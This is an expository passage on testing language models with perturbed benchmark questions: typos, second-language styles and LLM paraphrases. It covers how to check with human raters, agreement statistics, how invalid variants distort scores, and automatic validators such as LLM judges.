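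Testing each kind of error separately can also mislead. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama's average score was +11.2 points, so adding its separate losses would considerably overstate the effect of combining the errors. A tester who expects users to make both kinds of error should include at least some variants that contain both.

These experiments don't represent real second-language writers, as the researchers stress. Human raters judged that only 60% to 73% of the style variants, depending on the first language, kept the question's meaning and the information needed to answer it. At a typo rate of 0.7, 63% of the typo variants did so. Damaged questions may therefore account for some of the 25 points that GPT-5.2 lost to style.

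### Raising the intensity without changing the test

Testers also need to know whether more errors of the same kind do more harm. If a program draws new typos for each edit rate, the heavier version may happen to alter less important words, which makes the comparison less reliable. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a French benchmark by giving each question a light variant and a heavy variant that keeps all the light variant's edits and alters at least one more word.

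The benchmark contains 4,200 sets from seven tasks. Each set has an original and two variants with the same kind of error. The errors are missing apostrophes ("dun" for "d'un"), missing accents ("ecole" for "école") and slips to a neighbouring key on the French keyboard. The researchers altered 5% and 10% of the words for accents and slips, but 2.5% and 5% for apostrophes, because fewer words contain an apostrophe.

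Six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points overall on the heavy variants. Keyboard slips caused the largest losses, from 0.9 to 4.0 points. They can be compared fairly with missing accents, which occurred at the same rate, but they were twice as frequent as missing apostrophes, which may explain part of that difference. More errors didn't always mean a larger loss. The largest Gemma 3 model lost less on the heavy keyboard slips than on the light ones, even though the heavy variants contained all the errors in the light ones.

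Yu and colleagues protected numbers and excluded edits that create a common confusion, such as "d'eux" ("of them") becoming "deux" ("two"). They also rejected keyboard slips that produce another common French word. As in other tests, these protections make the edits somewhat less realistic. Requiring two levels of editing also reduces realism, because it excludes questions with too few editable words, which are probably shorter than average.

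### Variants written by a language model

An LLM can make changes that most fixed rules and random edits can't, such as rephrasing a whole question, putting it in legal or childish language, or restating it with a double negative. In *perturber*, 16 operators use an LLM. One of them prompts it to rewrite a text with natural human typos, which testers can compare with rule-based typos.

Language models don't always rewrite text as instructed. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for most of their rewriting but the older GPT-4o mini for typos, because stronger models tended to correct the text silently or refuse to add errors. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o mini refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, typically because they contained explicit language. That is only 0.06%, but the missing questions are not a random sample,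 and a test of content moderation might lose many more.

A model's paraphrases may also be easier to understand than what people write. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase questions and found that this usually did less harm than editing words. Across six benchmarks, the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 6.5 for the most harmful word edit. GPT-5 lost 5.7 and 9.3 points respectively. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be more robust to rewording, or that the paraphrasing model may standardise the language and make the questions easier. A small loss on model-written paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a model copes with the varied ways people phrase questions.

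Variants written by a language model are also hard to reproduce. The same prompt can produce different wording each time, and the company that runs the model may change or withdraw it. Saving the variants solves this for later tests of the same questions, but another team that applies the method to new questions will get a somewhat different test. Nobody can list the probabilities of the possible rewrites, so the sample-size formula applies only to that model with that prompt.

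Rules can limit how much of a rewrite depends on the LLM. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses a two-stage pipeline to change sentence structure. Rules determine which changes a sentence allows, such as turning active into passive, the pipeline picks one of them at random with equal probability, and the LLM rewrites the sentence. The possible changes and their probabilities are therefore known, and only the final wording depends on the model.

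### Spending a fixed budget

The same combination of rules and random selection suits a whole test. Using rules to set the categories guarantees that each one appears, and picking cases at random within each category keeps the designer's habits out of the sample. Suppose a team has 400 arithmetic questions like the one about pencils and can collect at most 3,000 model answers.

| Part of the test | Categories | Answers |
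|---|---|---|
| Original questions | – | 400 |
| Single typing errors | neighbouring key, missing letter, swapped letters, missing space, missing punctuation | 5 × 300 = 1,500 |
| Changes to the content | new number with a recomputed answer, irrelevant sentence added | 2 × 300 = 600 |
| Pairs of typing errors | all 10 pairs of the five kinds | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| Paraphrases by an LLM | one fixed prompt | 300 |

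For each category with 300 variants, the program randomly picks 300 of the 400 questions and makes one variant of each. It then randomly picks the word and letter to edit, leaving numbers unchanged. It derives the random seed from the question's identifier and the category, so the team can rebuild every variant except the paraphrases, which it saves.

Each category of 300 variants has a 95% chance of revealing a failure that affects 1% of its variants. With the same 95% chance, the 20 variants for each pair of typing errors can reveal only failures that affect about 14% of them, while all 200 pair variants together can reveal one that affects 1.5%. The team should therefore use the individual pairs only to check for unexpectedly high failure rates.

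To estimate the harm to users, the team labels the errors in a sample of real messages. Suppose the five typing errors make up 40%, 20%, 15%, 20% and 5% of them. The team multiplies each category's failure rate by its share and adds the results. If about 10% of the variants in every category turn a right answer wrong, the standard error of this weighted rate is about 0.9 percentage points, assuming the categories are independent.

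If the team had drawn all 1,500 typing errors in their real proportions, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, but the rarest error would have only 75 variants, too few to reliably reveal a failure that affects less than about 4% of them. Sampling each category equally therefore covers rare errors much better but makes the estimate for users slightly less precise. If the team has no real messages to label, it can run the same test but should report a separate failure rate for each category, because it has no basis for combining them into one figure for users.

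## Checking variants with human annotators

The 3,000-answer test plan includes 2,600 variants, and the stated answer will no longer be correct for some of them. Moradi and Samwald's annotators needed about a minute per variant, so one person would take about 43 hours to check them all. Testers usually check a sample instead and use it to estimate how many of the rest are invalid.

### The procedure

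1. Draw variants at random, separately for each operator and edit rate, and take each one from a different item where possible.
2. Train the raters on examples with known answers.
3. Show each variant alone and ask the rater for its answer. Then show the original beside it and ask the remaining questions.
4. Have at least two raters judge each variant independently.
5. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.
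6. Report the number of variants checked, the pass rate for each operator and edit rate, and how often the raters agreed before anyone settled their disagreements.

Sampling each operator separately matters because a pooled result can hide a bad one. If one operator out of five ruins 20% of its variants and the others ruin none, the pooled failure rate is only 4%.

Raters should also answer separate questions instead of giving one overall mark. Here are four versions of the pencil question's first sentence.

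| Variant | Same answer? | All information there? | Readable? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencild and gives away 6. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 penqils and gives away 6. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mia buys 3 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 12. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mia buys 3 boxes of pencils and gives away 6. | no | no | yes | yes |

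Whether a variant is valid depends on the answer and the information. A variant that is hard to read or implausible can still be a fair test, though an unrealistic one. The variant with swapped numbers would get a high mark for overall quality because nothing looks wrong with the sentence.

Raters see the variant alone first because, once they have read the original, they know what a garbled word is meant to be. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers only the altered text when asking how natural it was and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. They showed both texts when asking whether one was a good paraphrase of the other.

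To check the crowdworkers, the researchers labelled 10% of the samples themselves and used them as control questions. Workers had to get at least eight of ten control questions right before they could start, and every later page of ten questions contained another one.

Raters should also judge some unaltered items as a baseline. Xu and colleagues included 50 original reviews, and the crowdworkers' judgment matched the recorded sentiment for only 86% of them. It matched for 69% of the reviews altered by TextFooler at the study's strongest setting. The mismatch rate was 31% for altered reviews and 14% for originals, so a fairer estimate of the alterations' effect is 17 points. This estimate is rough, because with about 50 reviews in each group the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 33 points.

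The wording of the question also affects the result. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that people may call two sentences "similar" if they differ in only a few words, even when the meaning has changed. They recommend asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning.

Researchers settle disagreements between annotators in different ways. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* describes using two raters, with a third person deciding when they disagreed. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, collected five judgments per variant and dropped any on which fewer than four raters agreed. Dropping disputed variants is safer for a test set that other people will reuse, because a model's wrong answer is weak evidence of a fault if careful readers can't agree on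 the right one.

### Measuring agreement

Two raters who both mark nearly everything as valid will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of variants on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

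Suppose two raters check 100 variants. Both mark 85 as valid and 5 as invalid, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater marking five of those as valid. They agree on 90%, so p_o = 0.90. Each rater marks 90% as valid, so p_e = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Both say valid | Both say invalid | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa |
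|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 15 | 10 | 91% | 0.69 |

A good operator produces few invalid variants, so kappa may well be low even if the raters are careful. The last row adds ten obviously broken variants to the first case. They raise kappa from 0.44 to 0.69, although the raters are no better at judging the difficult variants. Testers should therefore report raw agreement and the pass rate next to kappa, and calculate kappa without any examples they broke on purpose.

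Researchers use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for more than two raters, and a weighted kappa for rating scales, where ratings of 4 and 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Wang and colleagues follow the convention that a Fleiss' kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 is moderate agreement and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is substantial.

### What a small sample can rule out

If every variant in a sample passes, some of the unchecked ones may still be invalid. The earlier sample-size formula, solved for the share instead of the number of variants, gives the highest invalid share that remains plausible at 95% confidence after n passes and no failures:

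p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If annotators find no invalid variants in a sample of 35, the true invalid rate could still be as high as 8.2%, or about one in twelve, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. For a sample of 100, the bound is 3.0%. Eight rewrites of one question provide less evidence than one rewrite of each of eight questions, because if a question is easy to damage, all eight of its rewrites may be invalid.

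### How invalid variants distort a score

If a share v of the variants is invalid, the accuracy a tester observes is a mixture:

observed accuracy = (1 − v) × accuracy on valid variants + v × accuracy on invalid variants

Suppose a model gets 80% of the original questions right, 77% of the valid variants, and 30% of the invalid ones, mostly by guessing. If 10% of the variants are invalid, its accuracy across all variants is 0.9 × 77% + 0.1 × 30% = 72.3%. The tester would report a drop of 7.7 points, although the drop on valid variants is only 3.

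Invalid variants inflate the measured loss in accuracy. The extra loss equals the share of invalid variants times the gap between the model's accuracy on valid and invalid variants, here 0.1 × 47 = 4.7 points. If annotators check 35 variants and find none invalid, up to 8.2% of all variants could still be invalid, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the extra loss would be 3.9 points, which is still more than the real loss.

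Invalid variants also lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose one model has 95% accuracy and another has 45%, neither loses accuracy on valid variants, and both get 30% of the invalid variants right. If 10% of the variants are invalid, the strong model appears to lose 6.5 points and the weak one 1.5. The tester would conclude that the better model is more fragile, although neither is fragile.

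### Two audits from 2026

Two recent audits of altered benchmark questions reached very different results.

| | *Individual and Combined Effects* | Romanou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Edits checked | typos; second-language style | typos, deleted stop words, merged words, split words |
| Typo program | MulTypo | AugLy |
| Typo rate | 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Benchmarks | three with fixed answers, three with open-ended tasks | six multiple-choice |
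| Requirement | overall meaning and all key information preserved | same correct answer, and nothing needed to reach it lost |
| Main judge | two members of the research team, plus a third for disagreements | an LLM |
| Variants judged | 45 per typo rate, 360 for style | 2,400 |
| Preserved | 88.3%, 76.7% and 63.3% for typos; 60.0% to 73.3% for style | 99.8% |

The edit rate can't explain the gap, because Romanou and colleagues used a typo rate between the two rates at which the other raters accepted 77% and 63% of the variants. The programs protect different but similar content from edits. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, and Romanou and colleagues kept their edits out of equations.

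The benchmarks probably explain part of it. In a multiple-choice question, the answer options help a reader work out what a garbled question means. IFEval, one of the open-ended benchmarks, requires responses to meet exact conditions, and a typo can change a keyword in those conditions.

The requirements also differ, because a variant that makes the meaning less clear but leaves the answer clear would satisfy Romanou and colleagues' rule and could fail the other one.

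The largest difference may be who judged the variants. The 99.8% comes from an LLM, which found five failures in 2,400 variants. Three experts also judged 35 variants for each combination of benchmark and edit, 840 in all. Romanou and colleagues report how often the experts agreed, but not how many variants they accepted.

The agreement figures suggest that the experts were much stricter than the LLM. The LLM rejected only 0.2% of the variants, and the experts' labels matched its labels in 94.0% of cases, so the experts must have rejected about 6%. The experts agreed with one another in 89.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.714, which for yes-or-no judgments implies that each expert rejected about a quarter of the variants. Both estimates are far above the LLM's rate, but they are inconsistent with each other, so the agreement figures may come from different samples or cover more than the yes-or-no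 question.

Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on these benchmarks from 78.6% to 74.4%. If even 6% of the variants were invalid and the model got 25% of those right by guessing among four options, the invalid variants would account for about 3.2 of the 4.3 points lost.

The lower rates also have problems. Each typo rate is based on 45 variants, and the benchmarks are weighted equally even though the open-ended ones supplied only five questions each. The 88.3% could therefore reflect anywhere from four to seven failures. The paper reports no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how often the two raters disagreed.

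At the lowest typo rate, raters accepted 91.7% of variants that combined the second-language style with typos, compared with at most 73.3% of variants with the style alone. Since adding typos can't repair a question, this gap suggests that the choice of questions matters a great deal. The researchers point out that the samples used different questions, and the 96 combined variants at each typo rate came from only 12 questions.

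### What the audit implies for GPT-5.2

The rule-based rewrites in second-language styles lowered GPT-5.2's arithmetic accuracy from 96.8% to between 71.7% (Arabic-style) and 87.4% (French-style). By the raters' standard, at least 26.7% of the rewrites in each style were invalid.

If GPT-5.2 kept its 96.8% accuracy on the valid rewrites and got every invalid one wrong, its overall accuracy would be 0.733 × 96.8 = 71.0%, slightly below its worst actual score. Invalid rewrites alone could therefore explain the whole loss in every style.

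The French-style result suggests that the explanation is less simple. If GPT-5.2 had answered all the valid rewrites correctly and no others, it would have scored at most 73.3%. It scored 87.4%, so it must have answered more than half of the rejected rewrites correctly too. Either the raters rejected many questions that were still answerable, or arithmetic questions stay valid after rewriting more often than the average across the six benchmarks. The audit included only ten arithmetic questions, too few to decide between these explanations.

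GPT-5.2's real loss from the Arabic-style rules could therefore be anywhere from zero to the full 25 points. Narrowing that range would require checking the arithmetic rewrites themselves and scoring the model separately on those that pass. The researchers suggest a similar analysis as future work.

### Earlier audits of adversarial examples

Most of what researchers know about how often variants are invalid comes from adversarial searches. These searches tend to collect invalid variants because changing the correct answer is an easy way to make a model's answer wrong.

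Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two search methods that replace words with synonyms. TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' minimum of 4. In another test, judges saw a mix of real and altered sentences and told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

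The researchers then tightened TextFooler's rules until people on average agreed, or nearly agreed, that its changes preserved the meaning. Its success rate against a BERT model fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, and by at least 71 percentage points on each of the five datasets. The stricter rules probably also blocked some valid replacements, so the drop overstates how many of the original successes were invalid. But it is strong evidence that most of the reported fragility depended on loose rules.

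Roughly half to two-thirds of the examples that people checked for *Adversarial GLUE* failed, so the share of invalid examples was closer to 60% than to the often-cited 90%. The 90% figure comes from counting every discarded example as invalid, since Wang and colleagues kept about a tenth of the adversarial examples they generated automatically with several searches. But automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before human checking, for fooling only some of the models or changing too many words, and an example that fools only some models can still be valid. Of the examples that people checked, 30% to 40% failed because the raters disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

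Wang and colleagues did not have anyone check the benchmark's distracting phrases and human-written tests, because they considered them valid by construction. The unchecked variants include the number tests of Naik and colleagues, whose annotators had agreed with the rule's label on only 91% of the pairs.

People don't necessarily write better variants than programs do. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to change single words in film reviews until a RoBERTa model misjudged the sentiment, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers saw the model's reaction after each change and succeeded for about half of the 170 reviews. Other people then rated the altered reviews.

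| Source of the new words | Successful variants that kept their sentiment | Variants with more grammar errors than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 58% | 35% |
| GeneticAttack | 86% | 37% |
| TextFooler | 93% | 57% |
| SememePSO (a dictionary of word meanings) | 82% | 22% |
| BAE (a language model) | 82% | 92% |

TextFooler's 93% looks surprisingly high next to the rating of 3.28 because annotators in the two studies answered different questions. In one of these reviews, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Raters still called the full review very negative, presumably because of the rest of the text, so the label stayed the same even though the phrase's meaning changed. A word-replacement operator therefore looks safer on long reviews than on single sentences.

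In *TaeBench* (2025), Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues audited variants for testing toxic-comment detectors. They generated 936,742 variants with 25 search methods that alter toxic comments until a detector classifies them as harmless. A variant is valid only if it is still toxic. One method replaced "incompetent idiots" with "capable geeks", and the detector correctly classified the result as harmless.

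Three annotators labelled samples of about 200 variants, and a fourth resolved disagreements. They judged that 88.5% of the raw variants were still toxic and 79.6% were natural. Automatic filters then removed 72% of the variants, many of them duplicates. Of the remaining variants, 94.2% were judged toxic and 86.0% natural. The rise in the share of toxic variants is about two standard errors, so the filters probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. About 6% of the filtered variants were still not toxic, and a detector that correctly labelled them non-toxic would be marked wrong.

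### Rule-based and model-written variants

Raters in the *Adversarial GLUE* study judged several kinds of edit under the same instructions, which makes comparing the edits fairer than it would be across separate studies. The table gives Fleiss' kappa among the five raters before filtering, for one sentiment task and two inference tasks.

| Kind of edit | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Inference (RTE) |
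|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Similar words from a list (TextFooler) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Words suggested by a language model | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrases by a neural network | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The raters agreed much more about texts with typos than about texts with replaced words. It made little difference whether the replacement words came from a list or a language model. The searches chose edits that fool a model, so ordinary random typos and synonyms might cause less disagreement, but there's no obvious reason to expect synonyms to cause less disagreement than typos.

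Newer models write better paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues had three AI experts rate GPT-4o's rewrites of benchmark questions from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Only 60% to 73% of rule-based second-language rewrites passed, but this is weak evidence about rules and models in general. The rules were meant to produce broken English, while GPT-4o was meant to paraphrase well, and the raters answered different questions.

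Invalid variants written by a model can be harder to notice than rule-based ones, which are more likely to look broken. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied how to guarantee that a chatbot recognises when a user asks whether it is human. The language model Vicuna rephrased one user message, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence is fluent but leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. Raters who judge only readability and plausibility would prefer it to the original. This is another reason to have raters answer the variant before they see the original.

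### What to do with a variant that fails

A tester can drop a failed variant, give it a new answer, or keep it and report the scores with and without it.

Dropping the variants that annotators reject is the simplest option, but it changes the mix of questions. Heavily edited variants and long questions probably fail the check more often, so the remaining variants may come from easier items. The tester should compare the score on the remaining variants with the score on the same items in their original form, not with the score on the full benchmark.

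Relabeling a variant makes sense when the raters agree on its new answer. With the 6 and the 12 swapped, the pencil question is still valid, and its answer is 6. A question that has lost a number has no answer, but it could be used in a separate test of whether the model points out the missing information.

Reporting scores on both the full set of variants and the accepted ones shows how much the conclusion depends on the raters' strictness. If the model loses 8 points on all variants and 7 on the accepted ones, the loss probably reflects a weakness in the model. If the loss shrinks from 8 points to 2, most of it came from variants the raters rejected.

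If the raters checked only a sample, the tester can't remove the invalid variants from the rest, but the distortion formula still gives a range for the real loss, as it did for GPT-5.2. If an operator often produces invalid variants, it is better to fix the operator (for instance, by protecting more words), make new variants and check a fresh sample.

Testers can also save work by checking only the variants that the model got wrong. In the example with 10% invalid variants, the model got 27.7% of all variants wrong. Removing the invalid variants among these errors raises its accuracy from 72.3% to 77.7%, close to the true 77%. The result is slightly too high because it still includes unchecked invalid variants that the model got right by chance. Raters who know they are looking at a model's mistakes may be too quick to call the variants invalid, so the tester should mix in some that the model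 got right. When comparing several models, the raters should check every variant that any model got wrong, and the tester should remove the invalid ones from every model's results.

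## Checking variants automatically

Automatic checks can cover all 2,600 variants in the test plan, while people check only a sample. Most of them measure something easier to compute than validity, such as whether the numbers match or whether two texts look alike, and each automatic check lets some invalid variants through.

### Numbers, formulas and edit distance

Protecting numbers during editing works for operators that change letters or words. An LLM that rewrites a whole question can still change a number, so the tester also needs to check the variant afterwards. A program extracts the numbers from the original item and the variant, and accepts the variant only if the numbers are the same and in the same order.

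*Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The pencil question has 85 characters, so a typo that replaces one character scores 1/85, or about 0.01. The table applies both checks to five variants whose stated answer is still 30.

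| Change to the pencil question | Correct answer | Same numbers? | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pencils" becomes "penqils" | 30 | yes | 0.01 |
| "12" becomes "15" | 39 | no | 0.01 |
| "6" and "12" change places | 6 | no | 0.05 |
| "12" becomes "a dozen" | 30 | no | 0.08 |
| "from each" follows "gives away 6" | 18 | yes | 0.11 |

The number check wrongly rejects "a dozen". Converting number words to digits before comparing would fix that, but comparing numbers cannot catch the problem with "from each". Rules that protect formulas also miss wording changes that alter the meaning. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of equations, but their LLM judge still found damage where typos split "greater than" or deleted "of" or "to" between quantities. Deleting "of" from the pencil question leaves "3 boxes 12 pencils", which could mean 12 pencils in total.

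Edit distance can find variants that an operator left unchanged, which score 0, and variants that it altered far more than its settings allow. It can't separate valid variants from invalid ones, since the typo "penqils" and a change from 12 to 15 get the same score.

### Similarity of sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

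cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score near 1 means the model represents the texts as nearly the same. The tester picks a threshold, such as 0.9, and rejects any variant that scores lower.

This check is unreliable for negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score, for instance 0.94 against 0.82, and the ninth gave both the same score. In a comparison on a large set of sentence pairs, the models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase about 23% of the time, even among the pairs that people had rated most alike.

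Long texts make the problem worse, because one word has less influence on the whole embedding. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields (2026)*, changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Any threshold that accepts the harmless change also accepts the negation. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, notes that some searches, including TextFooler, compare only a window of about 15 words around each replacement. This makes the score more sensitive to a single word but doesn't make the embedding model better at handling negation.

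Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 between their variants and the originals, and they treat this as support for their claim that the edits preserve meaning. It is weak support, because a sentence and its negation can score 0.98.

### Grammar checks

A grammar check counts the errors in a text or estimates how probable its wording is. The tester compares the variant's result with the original's, because benchmark questions also contain mistakes. Morris used the language model GPT-2 to compare each replacement word with the word it replaced, and rejected replacements that were roughly seven or more times less probable.

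This check does not work for typos because it rejects the misspellings the test needs. For replaced words and paraphrases, it removes broken sentences but passes fluent questions whose answer has changed, such as the one in which Mia buys boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 12.

A variant can look right and still have a different answer from the original. For *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had crowdworkers label pictures from five programs that generate test images for classifiers. One program altered photographs of house numbers. Two automatic validators accepted all of its images, and people recognised 90% of them as house numbers, but only 9% of the recognisable ones still showed the original digit. The program kept only images that the classifier labelled differently from the original digit, which favours images whose digit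 has changed, so a test that keeps every variant would probably have a higher share with the original digit.

### An LLM as judge

An LLM judge receives both texts and an instruction, and returns a verdict or a rating. Of these checks, only this one can address validity directly. Hu and colleagues prompt the judge to decide whether a rewrite poses exactly the same problem with the same correct answer. They instruct it to ignore wording, filler words and order, but to answer no if the rewrite reverses a relationship, changes a limit such as "at least", adds or drops a condition, or reveals an intermediate result.

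The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had also written most of the rewrites. The researchers read 20 arithmetic questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in the original form and wrongly in a conversational rewrite. The judge had approved all 20 rewrites, but three had changed the meaning of the question.

Tran tested the operators in *perturber* by having Llama 3.3 70B compare 313 variants with their originals, three times each, and decide whether the meaning was the same. Because a variant can keep its meaning simply because the operator barely changed the text, Tran also measured edit distance. The median distance was 0.13 for character edits and up to 0.52 for rewrites by an LLM, so the operators did change the text substantially.

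Tran considered embedding similarity as the second measure but rejected it as redundant. Its rank correlation with the judge's verdicts was 0.57, where 1 means the two order the variants identically and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.37, which Tran calls nearly independent. These descriptions fit the numbers only loosely, because 0.57 is far from duplication and −0.37 is a moderate correlation. Embedding similarity's failure on negation is a better reason to leave it out.

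| Operators | Share judged to keep the meaning |
|---|---|
| Formatting, normalisation and padding | 1.00 each |
| Words | 0.74 |
| Mean of all operators meant to keep the meaning | 0.67 |
| Operators meant to change the content (negative control) | 0.15 |

The negative control shows that the judge doesn't approve everything. But some of its operators make obvious changes, such as inserting new instructions into a question, and the control doesn't test whether the judge notices a missing "not". In one of Tran's examples, the judge approved a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which almost certainly has a different answer.

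The operators that alter characters, add an emotional or personal introduction, or rearrange structured data lowered the mean. Tran's explanation for the character edits is that they disturb the text heavily but a reader can still recover the meaning. Either the judge was wrong about many of these edits, as this explanation implies, or the operators damage the text. Tran collected no human ratings that could settle the question.

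The test also exposed two bugs in the software, which Tran fixed. Such a test is probably most useful for finding bugs, since a faulty operator can get a low score even with little data. All 313 pairs came from six hand-picked inputs, so the scores are weak evidence of how the operators treat real benchmark questions. At most two of the six were in JSON, the format that one family of operators edits.

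### Calibrating a judge against people

To check whether a judge can replace annotators, a tester gives both the same variants. Romanou and colleagues did this separately for word edits and for paraphrases.

For word edits, the judge was GPT-5. It agreed with the experts on 94.0% of the 840 variants they rated, but it rejected only five variants in total, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them about as often. The judge and the experts disagreed on about 50 variants. Even if all five rejections were among the 840 and the experts agreed with each one, the judge caught only about one in ten of the variants that the experts rejected.

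GPT-4o rated its own paraphrases from 1 to 5. Its rating equalled the experts' rounded average 83.3% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.678, but the rank correlation was only 0.447. Nearly all the experts' ratings were 4 or 5, so GPT-4o could often match them by giving high scores, even without agreeing on which paraphrases were better.

The researchers also included some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to show raters what the low end of the scale was for. Such items inflate kappa, as the ten broken variants did in the earlier example, but they raise a rank correlation much less. Suppose an expert and a judge each give 90 of 100 paraphrases a 5 and the other ten a 4, and they agree on only one of the 4s, as expected by chance. Now suppose the sample also includes five nonsensical paraphrases that both rate 1.

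| | 100 ordinary paraphrases | With five nonsensical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 82% | 83% |
| Weighted kappa | 0 | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0.37 |

This judge does no better than chance at telling a 4 from a 5, yet its kappa looks excellent. Romanou and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. If those figures include the planted items, GPT-4o may have recognised the obviously bad paraphrases and done little better than chance on the rest.

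Newer models also agree with people on most items but miss most of the faulty ones. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to pick the better sentence in 348 English pairs, each already judged by about 20 people. The sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, and one is labelled as acceptable. The models sided with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But when at most half of the people supported the official label, the models caught the problem 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 47% for a single person.

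There were only 19 such pairs in English. In a Quebec French set with 112, the models caught 38% to 46% and one person caught 50%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but high agreement did not make a model better than one person at finding bad labels in either language.

### When the checker is at fault

A search for adversarial examples counts a success when the tested model F changes its answer and a similarity model S approves the edit:

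F(x) ≠ F(x′) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here x is the original, x′ the variant and ε the threshold. Morris, who also led the audit of TextFooler, points out that the condition can hold because S is wrong. In his example, the premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the search changes the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The inference model correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, but the similarity score stays high, so the search records a fault in the inference model. Morris calls this a *second-order adversarial example* because it fools the similarity checker.

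He measures how easily this happens as follows:

1. Attack the tested model with synonyms, using S as the filter, and record the success rate.
2. Attack S itself by replacing at least three words with their opposites, and record how often the score stays above ε.
3. Repeat both attacks at many thresholds and plot one success rate against the other.
4. Divide the area under the curve by the product of the two highest success rates.

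If the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5. A good checker lets many synonym attacks through before it lets many antonym attacks through, which gives a score near 1.

Morris compared two similarity models on nine combinations of dataset and tested model. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73, and BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, scored between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder scored higher on all nine, though once by only 0.001. Synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks, and Morris infers from this that most adversarial examples reveal real faults in the tested model. The inference is shaky because many sentences don't contain three words with listed antonyms, so the antonym attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the checker. Some of the successful synonym attacks may also have changed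 the meaning.

Testers can apply the same idea more simply by running any checker on variants they know to be good or bad. *Judge Reliability Harness (2026)* does this for LLM judges that grade answers. It makes some edits that should reverse the judge's verdict and others, such as reformatting and paraphrasing, that should not change it. Testers can then measure the share of bad variants the judge catches and the share of good ones it wrongly rejects.

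### What filtering does to the scores

Hu and colleagues calculated each operator's effect on accuracy for all variants and again for only those that their judge approved.

| Operator | Kept by the judge | Loss before filtering | Loss after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the question | 73% | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Tighten the wording but keep the order | 83% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Conversational speech | 89% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
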